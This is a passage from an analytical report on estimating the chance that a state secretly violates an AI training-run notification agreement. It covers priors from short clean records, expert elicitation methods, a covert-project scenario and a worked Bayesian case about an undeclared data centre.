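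Winkler and colleagues became interested in this problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare genetic disorder. Hers was the first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives, so the rule of three put the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Using that upper limit, and given that the disorder affects one baby in 250,000, Casey had a 1.8% chance of being ill. This supposedly conservative figure made the danger look smaller, because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result less likely to be correct. After consulting medical experts, the three chose a more realistic starting distribution, which gave an average false-positive rate of one in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance of illness.

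They conclude that the average is the right figure for Bayes' rule, and the same applies to a treaty. The upper bound is useful for showing how little ten party-years can rule out. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that using upper bounds for several inputs in one calculation makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests.

### A clean record from weak monitors

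The notification agreement's monitors would not catch every violation. If they detect each one with probability d, the chance of detecting a violation in any party-year is p·d, and the chance of ten party-years without a detection is (1 − p·d)^10. The upper bound on p is therefore the bound for perfect detection divided by d. With a detection probability of 30%, it rises from 25.9% to 25.9% / 0.3, or about 86%.

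| Detection probability | 95% upper bound | Estimate from Laplace's start | Estimate from Jeffreys' start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 43% | 14% | 7.9% |
| 30% | 86% | 26% | 18% |
| 10% | None | 41% | 37% |
| 0% | None | 50% | 50% |

If the detection probability is below about 26%, the clean record cannot rule out any violation rate, even one at which both parties cheat every year. The estimates in the last two columns move back toward 50%, the average of both starting distributions. An analyst who reports the 41% in the fourth row has learned almost nothing from the monitors and is mostly repeating an assumption that nobody holds.

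By 1985, the Biological Weapons Convention had accumulated 900 party-years with no apparent violation. The rule of three would have put the violation rate below 0.33%, but the true rate was at least 1.7%. An analyst who assumed a detection probability of 10% would have got a bound of 3.3%, which is high enough to include 1.7%.

The upper bound falls slowly with time. A two-party agreement with perfect monitoring needs 59 party-years with no detected violation, or about 30 years, to bring the bound down to 5%. If monitoring has a 30% chance of detecting a violation, the agreement needs about a century.

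### Borrowing from older treaties at a discount

An analyst who thinks the nuclear record has some relevance to AI can include it at reduced weight. The standard tool is the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000 for combining old clinical data with new. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1. For simple counts, this means multiplying the old cases and party-years by w before adding them to the new ones.

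The nuclear record contains seven weapons programmes in about 8,700 party-years, rounded here to 8,000. Starting from the Jeffreys prior and adding the ten clean party-years gives

estimated rate = (0.5 + 7w) / (1 + 8,000w + 10)

| Weight on the nuclear record | Party-years borrowed | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,000 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 80 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 4.5% |

Using 8,700 would change the third estimate only to 2.6%. Changing the weight from 1% to 0.1% more than quadruples the result, although both seem like sensible ways to express "not very relevant". The estimate also depends on which event is counted. The seven cases are new programmes, and at a weight of 1%, counting the roughly 84 party-years they lasted would raise the estimate to 1.5%.

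In principle there is a best weight. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives it for the purpose of predicting new data. For a single rate, it is

w = 1 / (2·N·D + 1)

where N is the size of the old sample and D measures how far the old rate is from the new one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the two rates are equal, D is zero and the old data deserve full weight. For the nuclear record, a weight of 1% is best if the true rate under the AI agreement is about 0.9%, and a weight of 0.1% is best if it is about 6.5%. The analyst therefore has to know the answer in order to choose the weight. The derivation also assumes much more new data than ten party-years, so these figures are only a rough guide.

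Reznik's formula implies that setting the weight ten times too high worsens predictions almost five times as much as setting it ten times too low. An analyst who is unsure how much to borrow should therefore generally borrow less.

The weight can't be estimated well from the data. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) treat the weight as unknown and estimate it along with everything else. When they apply this to two drug trials with nearly identical results, the estimated weight hardly changes from its starting value. Even with unlimited data and perfect agreement between the trials, a starting average of 50% would rise only to 60%. If the trials disagree at all, the estimated weight falls to zero as the data grow, according to *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023).

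Pawel and colleagues suggest that how much we can learn about the weight depends on the number of data sets, and two data sets allow only one comparison, however large they are. The notification agreement's clean record adds very little information. Ten party-years without a violation were 94% probable with a weight of 1% on the nuclear data and 67% probable with a weight of 0.1%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

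Another approach is to use a hierarchical model. As Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *From priors to performance*, such a model gives each data set its own rate and assumes that all the rates come from a common distribution. The more similar the rates in past agreements were, the more weight the model gives them. This is attractive because the variation among treaties then determines how much their data are discounted.

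But the model needs data on enough treaties to estimate how much their violation rates vary. Suppose the analyst has only two rates, 0.08% per party-year for the NPT and 1.4% for the Washington–Moscow treaties. A conventional 95% prediction interval for the rate in a third group of treaties, calculated from these two on the log-odds scale, runs from practically 0 to practically 100%. Adding the chemical and biological treaties would narrow the interval, but the analyst would still be estimating the variation from a handful of groups whose records count different things.

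Chen and colleagues also describe a safeguard called the robust meta-analytic prior, which mixes the historical information with a vague distribution in case the history is misleading. A simple version uses the full nuclear record as the historical part and the Jeffreys prior as the vague part. If the two parts start with equal weight, the estimate after ten party-years without a violation is 0.8%. If the nuclear part starts with only 10% of the weight, the estimate is 2.8%. The safeguard protects against a bad analogy, but to set the starting weights the analyst still has to judge how likely the analogy is to be bad.

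### Davidson's estimate of an unprecedented event

In 2021 Tom Davidson faced a similar problem at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. He wanted to estimate the probability that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and for no more money. Nobody had built it in 64 years of trying, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

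Davidson, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), rejects that answer because Laplace's rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year, and ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. He replaces it with four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success on the first attempt
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast failures lower the estimate
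- the date from which to count attempts
- the definition of an attempt, such as a calendar year or a year of one researcher's work

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the estimate after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule sets N to 2 and v to 1, while the Jeffreys prior sets N to 2 and v to one half. Davidson took his first-trial probability from reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His central choice was 1/300 a year, which gives 1/364 after 64 failures and about 4% by 2036. Counting researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years gave higher figures. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

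He suggests that the method could also apply to political events whose annual chance nobody has a good idea of, such as a socialist revolution in the United States. A first treaty violation fits that description fairly well. Here a "success" is a violation, an attempt is one party-year, and the table uses one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Where it comes from | After ten clean party-years |
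|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Laplace | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10 | Share of Washington–Moscow party-years with a hidden violation | 5% |
| 1 in 70 | US findings against Moscow per party-year | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,200 | New weapons programmes per party-year under the NPT | 0.08% |

The clean record halves the 10% figure and hardly affects the last figure. Davidson similarly found that very low estimates for AGI came mainly from a low first-trial probability rather than from the decades of failure. An analyst who gives a low violation rate for a young AI agreement is likewise relying mostly on older treaties rather than on the agreement's own record.

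A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, doubts that a "first trial" is clearly defined or has any sensible probability, and calls the method "useless". The objection has some force for AGI, where it is hard to say when serious attempts began, but a treaty's first party-year is well defined because the treaty has a date of entry into force. The probability of a violation in that year is still a judgement, and Davidson concedes that different people using his method would reach different results.

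Another objection, raised in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, is that if the method works, the same starting probability should also work for other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. An analyst could run a similar test on treaties by applying one first-trial probability to a dozen older agreements as they stood after five years, then checking whether later violations were as frequent as predicted. Davidson lists a similar test of his own method as future work.

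He also admits that the method leaves out evidence about how close anyone is to success. This is a serious gap in a final forecast of AGI, but it matters less here because the analyst later uses the likelihood ratio to add the evidence about a particular state.

### Walley's case for an interval

The statistician Peter Walley argued that someone who knows almost nothing about a rate should not express that ignorance as one number. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007), which builds on his work, holds that no single probability distribution can represent complete ignorance.

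The estimate from Laplace's rule depends on how the analyst divides the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, "violation" and "no violation", the rule gives a 1/12, or 8.3%, chance of a violation. Suppose the analyst instead divides violations into hidden clusters and runs split among several firms, and treats all three outcomes alike. The rule then starts with one imaginary case of each, and the chance of some violation nearly doubles to 2/13, or 15%, although the analyst has learned nothing new about either party.

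Engineers face the same problem with rare breakdowns. In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) give the example of a system with four redundant components. Of 36 recorded failures, 35 involved a single component and one involved two. Three or four components never failed together. The estimated share of failures that would hit all four ranged from 0.1% to 2.5%, depending on the starting distribution, and the paper calls this variation "somewhat alarming".

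Walley's solution is to use a set of starting distributions and report the lowest and highest estimates they produce. Each distribution has an average rate t and a strength s, measured in imaginary observations. After n party-years with no observed violation, the estimate is s·t / (n + s). If t can be anything from 0 to 1, the estimates range from 0 to s / (n + s). For ten party-years, that is 0 to 9% if s is 1 and 0 to 50% if s is 10. Troffaes and colleagues find values of s from 1 to 10 reasonable for their problem, but nobody has established a suitable range for treaties.

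If monitors can miss violations, starting from complete ignorance keeps the upper end of the interval at 100%, no matter how many years pass without a detected violation. This is because one of the starting distributions is almost certain that both parties cheat every year. A single clean year would refute it if detection were perfect. When detection is imperfect, ten years without a detected violation are unlikely under that distribution but still possible, so a belief held with near-certainty survives them. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) is about problems of this kind, where nobody observes the quantity of interest directly.

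The analyst therefore has to limit the set, for example by using the adjusted range of 5% to 58%. With s between 1 and 10, ten party-years without a violation give the following intervals.

| Detection probability | Interval for the violation rate | Posterior with a likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No record yet | 5% to 58% | 34% to 93% |
| 30% | 1.5% to 50% | 13% to 91% |
| 100% | 0.5% to 29% | 4% to 80% |

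These intervals are too wide for a minister to judge whether a violation is likely. But they show that the clean record has mainly lowered the bottom of the range, and that better monitoring would lower the top. A single figure such as 4.5% would show neither. Walley's method still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the limits on t and s, and limits that are too narrow can make the answer look more certain than it is.

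### When these methods fail

All of these calculations treat the ten party-years as separate tests of whether a state will cheat. But a government might decide once, when it joins, whether to run a hidden programme. If each party's decision holds for all five years, the record contains two observations instead of ten. The upper bound is then 78% even with perfect monitoring, Laplace's estimate is 25% and the Jeffreys estimate is 17%.

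Detection can fail in a similar way. If monitors have an independent 30% chance each year of finding a violation, they have an 83% chance of catching a programme that runs for five years. But if the state has found a way to hide the programme from them, every year's inspection will miss it for the same reason. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure, and have regarded it as a leading reason redundant systems fail since the Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s. Monitoring methods that all depend on the same chip inventory would have this weakness.

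The rate can also change while the analyst is measuring it. Suppose each party's annual chance of cheating starts at 1% and doubles every year as AI becomes more valuable. The chance of five years without cheating is still about 52%, but in the sixth year each party has a 32% chance of cheating, far above Laplace's 8.3%. Reznik notes that when the current rate drifts, it makes sense to discount the older part of the new record as well. Doing so with only five years of data leaves the analyst with almost none. Davidson's model has the same fault, since it assumes a constant chance on every trial. He found that a more realistic model, in which researchers must complete several steps, agreed with his own within a factor of two after a few decades, but AI agreements will not have that much data for a long time.

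Finally, the first violation may change how both parties behave afterwards. If one occurred in the sixth year, Laplace's rule would raise the estimate from 1/12 to 2/14, or 14%, but this assumes that both parties would carry on as before, which they probably would not. The United States left the INF Treaty five years after it first accused Russia of a violation, while the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led governments to strengthen inspections. A first hidden training run could likewise end the notification agreement or lead to much better monitoring. The methods in this section can at most estimate the chance of that first violation, and an analyst would need a new model for the years after it.

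## Using expert judgement in place of missing frequencies

Every estimate from a short clean record depends on judgements, such as how much weight the nuclear record deserves or how far untested verification should raise a borrowed rate. Groups usually make these judgements better than a single analyst does, and researchers have tested several ways of questioning a group. Simple methods such as averaging independent estimates have done well, while a technique that intelligence agencies teach has done poorly.

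### The IDEA protocol

Structured elicitation means collecting probabilities from experts by a fixed procedure. The IDEA protocol takes its name from its four steps:

1. Investigate: each participant studies the question alone and writes down a probability, a range and the reasons.
2. Discuss: everyone sees the others' answers under pseudonyms, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and the wording.
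3. Estimate: each participant privately gives a second answer.
4. Aggregate: the organisers average the second answers.

The protocol is adapted from the Delphi method, but participants don't have to reach a consensus. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested it in 2018 by asking 76 participants, divided into eight groups, to predict 14 future measurements from the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual answers. Discussion improved the answers further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

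*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) applies the protocol to a question closer to AI agreements. Participants imagined that an American developer builds an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold by the end of 2035. They estimated the chance that the US government would lead the project, meaning it would decide when training starts and stops and acquire the finished model. The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in the three-hour online workshop.

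After giving their first estimates, the participants saw one another's answers and then data on 35 American innovations in five reference classes.

| Reference class | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

A simple statistical model that treated the five classes as equally relevant gave 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. The participants' final average was 34%, with forecasters at 28% and policy experts at 40%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Participants who expected companies to stay in charge argued that the government lacks in-house expertise, moves slowly, and could acquire a system after a company had built it.

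Considerations like these are a good reason to ask people instead of averaging the classes, but nobody can yet tell whether they made the estimate more accurate. The workshop also had little effect on the estimates. Eight of the eleven participants raised theirs slightly because of the historical data, and the average interval went from 49 to 50 percentage points wide. The first estimates explained 90% of the variation in the final ones, so a short survey would probably have produced nearly the same number.

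The discussion was more useful for catching misreadings. One question was how likely the military or intelligence agencies were to control a government-led project, if there was one. Several participants at first missed the "if", so their early answers were invalid. A panel on treaty compliance could easily make a similar mistake by confusing the chance that a state cheats with the chance that its cheating succeeds.

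For the notification agreement, the organisers could ask the panel whether a particular party is hiding a run above the threshold, and show it the rates from older treaties. They should not show the panel the satellite images of the suspicious building, so that the images count only once, in the likelihood ratio. The final range may still be wide. If the panel's interval ran from 11% to 61%, as in the workshop, a likelihood ratio of 10 would change it to 55% to 94%.

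### Cooke's method

The IDEA protocol normally gives every participant equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to give more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge how uncertain they are. Each expert answers perhaps ten or twenty calibration questions whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each quantity they are asked about, experts give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

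Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should see 5% of the true values fall below the range, 45% in its lower half, 45% in its upper half and 5% above it. If s is the actual share in each band and p the expected share, the organisers calculate

D = Σ s × ln(s / p)

and compare 2·N·D, where N is the number of questions, with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. An information score rewards narrow ranges. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get none.

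The table works through three invented experts who have each answered 20 questions.

| Expert | True values in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Slightly overconfident | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 55% |
| Very overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0% |

The second expert gets the most weight despite poorer calibration, because their ranges are much more informative. The third expert gives the narrowest ranges, but the true value falls outside half of them.

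Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2017 and found that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in all but one when they scored experts on the same questions used to set the weights, a test that favors the method. When they set the weights with some questions and tested them on others, the advantage shrank, though Cooke's weights still did better in most studies. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in a similar check of older studies. The method is probably worth using when good calibration questions exist, mainly because it removes badly overconfident experts.

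Good questions for testing experts are hard to find for AI agreements. An expert could correctly say how many undeclared sites inspectors later found in Syria, or how much power a known data centre used last month, and still have no idea whether a government would order a secret training run. Cooke's weights are therefore better suited to technical inputs, such as the number of chips a building could hold, than to the prior itself.

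### What forecasting tournaments showed

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran tournaments in which thousands of people forecast events such as elections, wars and treaty signings. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a short training course that taught them to start from a reference class and to average their estimates when they had several.

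Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. An improvement of that size would reduce a score of 0.20 to between about 0.18 and 0.19. That is a good result for an hour of training, but it is small compared with the tenfold disagreements that different reference classes can produce. The training also covered several skills, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from teaching comparison classes.

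The squared error of an average forecast is never higher than the average of the individual forecasters' squared errors. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%, and it doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average about 0.12, while the average forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.09. The difference always equals the variance of the forecasts, so averaging helps more when the forecasters disagree more. The best forecaster can still beat the average, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

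The Good Judgment Project combined training with teamwork, selection of the best forecasters and statistical adjustments to the averaged forecasts. Philip Tetlock, one of its leaders, and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. These figures measure the combined effect of these methods, so an analyst who only averages a few colleagues' estimates should expect a smaller gain.

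The averaging method also matters when probabilities are small. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 40%, the ordinary average is about 20%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 8%. Tournament teams often averaged the log-odds and then moved the result further from 50%. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of information. A compliance panel whose members have all read the same few treaty histories should probably leave it out.

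A more serious difference between the tournaments and compliance work is how soon forecasters learn whether they were right. Most tournament questions resolved publicly within about a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Findings on the four concealed weapons programmes discussed earlier took about 11 years on average. A panel could forecast whether a state will refuse an inspection by June and score the forecast in July, but it might never be able to score its forecasts about hidden training runs.

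Skill at forecasting politics may not carry over to AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, finds that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in political forecasting) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

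Underestimating AI progress could bias a compliance estimate in either direction, because faster progress makes a secret run more valuable but may also make it unnecessary. An analyst should therefore ask the panel separately about the pace of AI progress, and check how the prior changes if progress is twice as fast as the panel expects.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, to stop analysts from favouring the first explanation that fits. In the version he published in 1999, the analyst lists all reasonable hypotheses and all significant evidence, then marks in a table whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst next drops items that fit every hypothesis equally well, and tries to disprove hypotheses instead of confirming them. The analyst then checks how much the conclusion depends on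 a few critical items, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and names future events that would change the conclusion.

Here is a simple table for the suspicious building, with some invented evidence added.

| Evidence | Undeclared run above the threshold | Commercial cloud provider | Run below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own substation and cooling units | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
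| Steady power use day and night | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| No sign of customers | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Very large chip purchases | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

An analyst who counts inconsistencies will rank the violation first, because no item in the table is inconsistent with it. But the table contains no priors, so counting works like assuming that the three hypotheses started out equally likely. Suppose that 2% of buildings like this house an undeclared run above the threshold, 88% are commercial and 10% house smaller runs. Suppose also that the items are independent and that each "inconsistent" means the evidence is four times less probable under that hypothesis. The probability of a violation is then 20%, and a commercial provider is the most likely explanation at 55%. With equal priors, the probability of a violation would have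 been 76%.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the technique on 50 intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). The analysts judged how likely a person was to belong to each of four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common various features were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. One group had recently taken a course in ACH and used that technique, while the others used whatever method they liked.

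The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group was slightly more accurate. Both groups tended to give a hypothesis more probability when the question listed its parts separately. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61% without any retraining.

In a 2019 paper, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel examined analysts' written work and found that those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. In 2020 Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared ACH with a step-by-step version of Bayes' rule. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people handle correlated evidence. Analysts who apply Bayes' rule correctly can still make the mistake of entering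 two versions of the same clue as independent evidence.

These experiments gave participants the hypotheses, so they could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which may be its most useful function. During the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, a table with an "artillery rockets" column would at least have reminded analysts of that possibility. An analyst can use ACH to list explanations and choose what to look for next, but needs another method to estimate their probabilities.

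### Breaking the question into parts

When no past case looks similar enough, an analyst can divide the question into smaller ones. A state hides a training run only if it has a motive, has the capability and decides to go ahead. The prior is therefore

P(motive) × P(capability, given the motive) × P(decision, given both)

Concealment is a fourth part, but it should not be multiplied with the others, because a hidden violation is still a violation. It affects the probability of detection, and it also affects the decision whether to violate, because a party may fear getting caught. The numbers below are invented.

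| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government sees an important gain from a secret run | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| It could gather enough undeclared chips and staff | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Its leaders have decided to do it | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Resulting prior | 1.6% | 11% | 30% |

Most of the spread comes from the decision, for which estimates vary by a factor of eight, compared with two for the motive and about 1.2 for the capability. A reliable source close to the leadership could therefore narrow the answer a lot, while another month spent counting chips would hardly help.

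The IAEA already has long experience with part of this work, which it calls acquisition path analysis. Specialists use what they know about a state's nuclear facilities and materials to map every technically plausible route to material for a weapon. A state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one or import what it needs. The specialists estimate how long each step would take and use the results to decide where to inspect. The agency deliberately makes no judgement about whether the state intends to follow any route, so its method covers capability and helps with concealment but gives no probability for the motive or the decision. An AI inspectorate could map routes such as hidden clusters, split runs and rented foreign computing in the same way, but the analyst would still have to estimate the motive and the decision, which matter most.

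Breaking a question down can also introduce errors. People easily forget routes that are missing from the diagram they are using. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several major branches, the probability people gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Another error is to treat linked parts as independent. A government with a strong motive is also more likely to have built up the capability, so the probability of each part must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier parts are true.

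One safeguard is to ask experts for the overall probability separately and compare it with the sum of the parts. At the workshop on the US government's role, participants estimated the probability of a government-led project overall and of each of five types, from a consortium of laboratories to legal compulsion of one company. For seven of the eleven participants, the five probabilities added up exactly to their overall estimate. Three were off by one percentage point and one by eight. This shows that most participants' estimates were consistent, but it doesn't show that they were accurate.

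### A covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a detailed estimate of this kind in July 2026. Its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to trace existing chips, control new ones and put nearly all of them in data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. In one branch, China also runs a covert project.

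To win, a covert project "must stay undetected and make fast enough progress". The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% in this scenario and concludes that such a project would not be worth trying.

The estimate depends mainly on how many chips China could hide, how fast it could progress with them, and whether anyone would notice. According to a reply from the AI Futures Project to a reader, China has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in the covert branch. That is 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, instead describes a hidden 1.5%, or about 3 million at the same date. The project's 80% interval for what China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence runs from 0.1% to 1.4%, so the branch assumes a fairly small hidden stock. The interval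 assumes that the United States carries out its side competently.

Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which would equal 0.15% to 0.8% of the 2029 stock. As a rough outside check, this makes the project's interval look plausible. Some of those chips would have worn out by 2029, but a government could add newer smuggled chips and chips it made or bought legally, so the check cannot rule out a larger stock.

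The speed of a covert project is harder to check. According to Astral Codex Ten, a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reader found it odd that the project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, since the scenario pauses AI about a year before superintelligence and makes new algorithms public. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power drives progress and the covert project has very little of it.

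The reply is reasonable, but the answer depends heavily on how much research speed increases with computing power. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which is 200 times what the covert project has. If speed were proportional to computing power, the covert project would take 200 years to do one year of that research. If speed grew as computing power raised to an exponent of 0.43, it would take about ten years, and with an exponent of 0.3, about five. Nobody has measured this exponent for research at that level, and published algorithms would help the covert project further.

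The chance of detection is uncertain too. One reader put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%, though that estimate was for a different plan, in which governments also dismantle the chip industry. If the covert project had a 30% chance of staying hidden, its chance of progressing fast enough would have to be below one in three for its overall chance of success to stay under 10%. More chips would make the project faster but easier to find, so multiplying a small project's chance of staying hidden by a large project's chance of progressing fast enough would overstate the chance of success.

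Even if the 10% is right, it is the chance of success given an attempt, and a compliance analyst needs the chance of an attempt. If a state has a 20% chance of starting a covert project and such a project has an 8% chance of winning, the chance of a winning covert project is 1.6%, but the chance of a violation is still 20%. Astral Codex Ten explains that, to check that the deal would survive, the plan assumes each side hides as much as it can. That is a sensible way to test a treaty, but it isn't a forecast that either side will cheat.

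A low chance of winning does make an attempt less attractive. If q is the chance of winning, G the gain from a win and L the loss from a failure, an attempt pays when

q × G > (1 − q) × L

With q at 10%, the prize must be worth more than nine times the loss. A government that expects superintelligence to settle its rivalry with the United States might well value the prize that highly. Its decision depends on the value of q that its leaders believe, and they may trust their own scientists more than American forecasters.

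Another reader argued that China would gain from signing and cheating whatever the outcome, because the deal would slow America down. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the chance of winning doesn't address this argument. But China would also get that benefit by complying, and could lose it if caught cheating, so the argument is only a weak reason to expect a signatory to cheat. A slower rival would still make a successful covert project more valuable, which raises G.

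Readers also disagreed about whether either government would want to try. One thought that leaders who feared AI enough to sign such a deal would be too afraid to run a covert project. Another replied that each side would still gain an advantage from a system slightly more powerful than the deal allows. Neither reader gave evidence about how leaders would decide, so the range for that part of the estimate should stay wide.

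The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions the scenario's account of China's motives. It estimates the American lead in AI models at about eight months and says China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, so Chinese leaders may not think they need a deal to avoid defeat. It also objects that the plan lets each country destroy the other's computing power but has no procedure for settling disputes first. A government that feared losing its data centres in an unrelated crisis might hide a cluster as insurance. Training an undeclared model on that cluster would violate the notification agreement even if nobody expected the model to win a race.

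### Choosing a method for each gap

The right method depends on what the analyst is missing.

| What is missing | Method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A way to choose between several past rates | IDEA panel that sees all of them | Keep evidence from the present case out of the room |
| A technical quantity, such as a site's chip capacity | Cooke's weights | Use calibration questions from the same field |
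| The chance of a public event within about a year | Average of trained forecasters | Score the forecasts afterwards |
| Alternative explanations for an indicator | ACH | Get the prior and likelihood ratios elsewhere |
| Any similar past case | Decomposition | Look for missing routes and linked parts |
| The chance that monitors would notice a violation | Route mapping, then trials against a team hiding something | Let the team choose its own method of concealment |

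These methods can also be combined. For the notification agreement, an analyst could divide the prior into motive, capability and decision, then use Cooke's weights to estimate capability and an IDEA panel to estimate the other two. An analyst with only an afternoon can still ask four colleagues to each write down a probability before discussing it, and average the answers.

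## From a prior to a reported compliance judgement, with a worked case

Suppose the notification agreement has been in force for five years when satellite images show a building that one of the two states never declared. It has far more cooling equipment than other buildings of its size, and electricity data show a large load that hardly varies between day and night. These suggest a data centre running one big job. An analyst in the other state must estimate the probability that the first state is hiding a training run above the threshold. Every number in this case is illustrative unless the text cites a source for it.

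There are several innocent explanations. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts (MW), and that smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw power around the clock. The building could also hold AI chips doing a run too small to declare. The analyst estimates from the cooling equipment that it could support 20 MW, enough for about 20,000 H100 chips. But according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the true cooling capacity can be twice or half what Epoch AI's model estimates, so the building may hold as few as 10,000 chips or as many as 40,000. The images also may not reveal who owns or uses the building, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

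### Three priors and one anomaly

Three analysts wrote down their priors before the images arrived. One chose 1%, roughly the share of NPT party-years that included a weapons programme. Another chose 5%, the bottom of the range adjusted for AI, and the third chose 20%, near the middle of that range. They agree that in a given year 64% of states hiding such a run and 8% of compliant states would produce an anomaly like this one. The likelihood ratio is 0.64 / 0.08 = 8, so by Bayes' rule each analyst multiplies their prior odds by 8.

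| Prior (illustrative) | Prior odds | Odds after the anomaly | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 8 to 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 8 to 4 | 67% |

The ratio of 8 already treats the images and the electricity data as one piece of evidence, because both signs can have the same innocent cause. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, needs both heavy cooling and steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite and power monitoring independent channels, but this is true only of the instruments, since a cloud over the site does not affect a meter. Suppose each sign appears in 80% of states hiding a run and 20% of compliant ones, a ratio of 4. If the signs were independent, 4% of compliant states would show both, and the combined ratio would be 16. If mines and similar sites raise that 4% to 8%, the correct ratio is 8.

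### A second report from an unknown source

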